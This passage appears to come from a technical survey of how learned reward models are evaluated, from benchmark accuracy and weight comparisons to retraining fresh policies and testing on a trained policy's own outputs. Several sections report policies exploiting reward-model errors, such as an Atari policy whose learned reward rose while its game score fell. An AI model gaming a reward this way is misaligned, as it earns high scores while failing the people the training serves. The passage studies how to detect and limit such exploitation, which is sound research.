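They also worked out what would happen if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the true reward, accuracy is 85%, and an output's expected true reward is 80% of its learned reward, with both measured from the mean. More optimisation would then keep raising the true reward. This happened in some of their experiments, but in others with similar accuracy the true reward eventually fell, so the errors in those experiments were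 not noise of this kind.

Results from 2026 are similar. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark scores by using each to train the same language model. The learned reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving on other tests and the other collapsed. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tested a version of accuracy that ignores errors among outputs with below-average rewards, since training rarely moves the policy toward those outputs. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

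Benchmarks predict a reward model's downstream results better when optimisation is mild. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-*n* results. For RLHF, the outcome also depends on whether the reward model and the policy were trained from the same base model.

### Comparing weights and rewards

In robotics, the reward is often a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a path and the discomfort it causes. Wilde and Alonso-Mora review two classes of measures for this setting. *Parameter-based* measures compare the learned weights with the true ones, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. *Reward-based* measures calculate the true reward of a path planned with the learned weights. Comparing weights tests attribution, since the weights of a linear function are its gradient, and comparing rewards tests behaviour.

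They show that both can fail. In one example, a robot plans a curved path for a user who weights length and jerkiness equally, at (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to these weights, each with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

| Weights used for planning | Cosine | True reward, path 1 | True reward, path 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the user's own | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
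| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The cosine doesn't show which estimate is better for a given path. Comparing the estimates with the true reward does, but a researcher who compared them only on path 1 would have picked the worse estimate for path 2.

In the worst case, neither measure guarantees anything about the other. Suppose the true weights are (0.51, 0.49) and the learned weights are (0.49, 0.51), so the cosine between them is 0.9992. One path has features (1000, 0) and another has (0, 1000). With the learned weights, the robot picks the second path and loses 20 units of true reward. If the features were ten times as large, the loss would be too. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss has no upper limit for any cosine below 1. They also prove that learned weights can earn a nearly perfect reward in one task and an arbitrarily low relative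 reward in another.

Random weights in three simulated tasks gave less extreme results. The average correlation between the cosine and the true reward was 0.41 to 0.45. The average correlation between the rewards in two versions of the same task was 0.44 for path planning, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Testing on several versions would help, but each version requires its own planning.

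### Ranking whole trajectories

Another test compares how the learned and true rewards rank *trajectories*, which are whole sequences of situations and actions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the *trajectory alignment coefficient* for this purpose. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, write it as

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

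where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ the numbers tied in only one ranking. It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Unlike R-squared, it does not change when someone adds a constant to the rewards of all trajectories.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 specialists to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the specialists had seen the coefficient while tuning, and 20% if they had not. With so few specialists, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the coefficient evidently helps people find and correct large mistakes.

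It is less suited to finding a rare one. The table shows several tests applied to the rare-action example, with 101 common actions whose rewards run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| R-squared on the data | 0.9995 |
| Ranking of 500 actions drawn from the data | 1, in 99.5% of samples |
| Ranking of all 102 actions, each counted once | 0.96 |
| Regret of an exact optimiser | 1 |

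The choice of trajectories is therefore critical. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used 500 trajectories per task to score rewards that a language model helped design for pandemic rules, insulin doses and traffic. For one version of the insulin task, a reward learned from the language model's preferences scored 0.85, while one the language model wrote directly scored 0.27. For one version of the pandemic task, both kinds of reward scored below zero.

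Their trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. That training does not encourage behaviour that the learned reward overrates, so the test can miss the errors that a policy trained on the learned reward would exploit. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) instead uses the trajectories generated while each method was learning, which are more likely to include such behaviour.

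Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues preferred ranking trajectories because training policies on these tasks takes a lot of computation and finding optimal ones is intractable. They add that ranking evaluates all the trajectories, not only the best. That helps someone who wants to understand the reward function, but optimisation depends mainly on the top of the ranking.

### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test is to freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch and measure the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) shows an Atari game in which the new policy's score from the frozen reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply.

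The original policy can hide such a fault. In many methods, the policy and the reward model learn together, so the reward model only has to be right about behaviour the policy is currently trying. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined this with a simulated runner called HalfCheetah. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained on the frozen reward.

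They suggest that the longer runs produced mostly examples of good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements with which every new policy starts. In a simpler task, where an agent should stay in one of two rooms, they could inspect the learned reward directly. They found falsely high rewards in the room that the original policy rarely entered, and some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. Trained reward models can therefore make the kind of error that Fluri and colleagues' worst case assumes. Averaging five reward models made the false rewards smaller, and all the new policies then did at least as well as the original ones.

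A successful retraining test is evidence only about the kind of optimiser and the amount of training used in the test. In the rare-action example, policy gradient could do well for thousands of units of time before it reached the bad action.

### Testing on the trained policy's own outputs

One could object that the developers in the rare-action example tested the reward model on the wrong distribution. The model's error is 2 on every output of the trained policy. R-squared is undefined there because the true rewards are all 0 and have no variance, but the average error shows the problem. The developers can then label the action correctly and train again.

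Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not consistently become more predictive when the test answers came from the language model they were about to train. This doesn't refute the reply, because the model produced those answers before training, when outputs that exploit the reward model may still be rare.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a reward model while using it to train a policy on mathematics problems. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key, and they checked its estimates against the key. Across 25,600 answers the policy gave during training, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074. The policy's score on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly the same as the 76.9% from training on the key itself. Random rewards added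 only 0.65 points. However, the reward model was overconfident on problems the policy mostly failed, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

Correcting the reward model also changes what the next policy will do. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a large reward model as the true reward. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The policy exploited the reward model less each round, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after four.

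*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old comparisons instead, giving more weight to answers that have become more likely under the new policy. This improved results on summarisation and chat. But if the new policy always takes an action that the old policy took once in 100,000 times, each old example of that action needs a weight of 100,000, and reweighting can't help if the old data contain no examples of it.

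Tests on the policy's outputs also miss good actions that the reward model underrates. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best for the learned one, and let $\hat J$ be the average learned reward. The true reward lost is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \bigl[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\bigr],$$

because $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is at least $\hat J(\pi^*)$. Testing on the trained policy's outputs measures only the second bracket. Suppose the rare action has a true reward of 10 and a learned reward of 0. The optimiser then picks the best common action, where the learned reward is exact, so the test finds no error even though the policy earns 1 instead of 10. When the true reward is known, researchers can look for this fault by training another policy on it and testing the reward model on that policy's outputs too.
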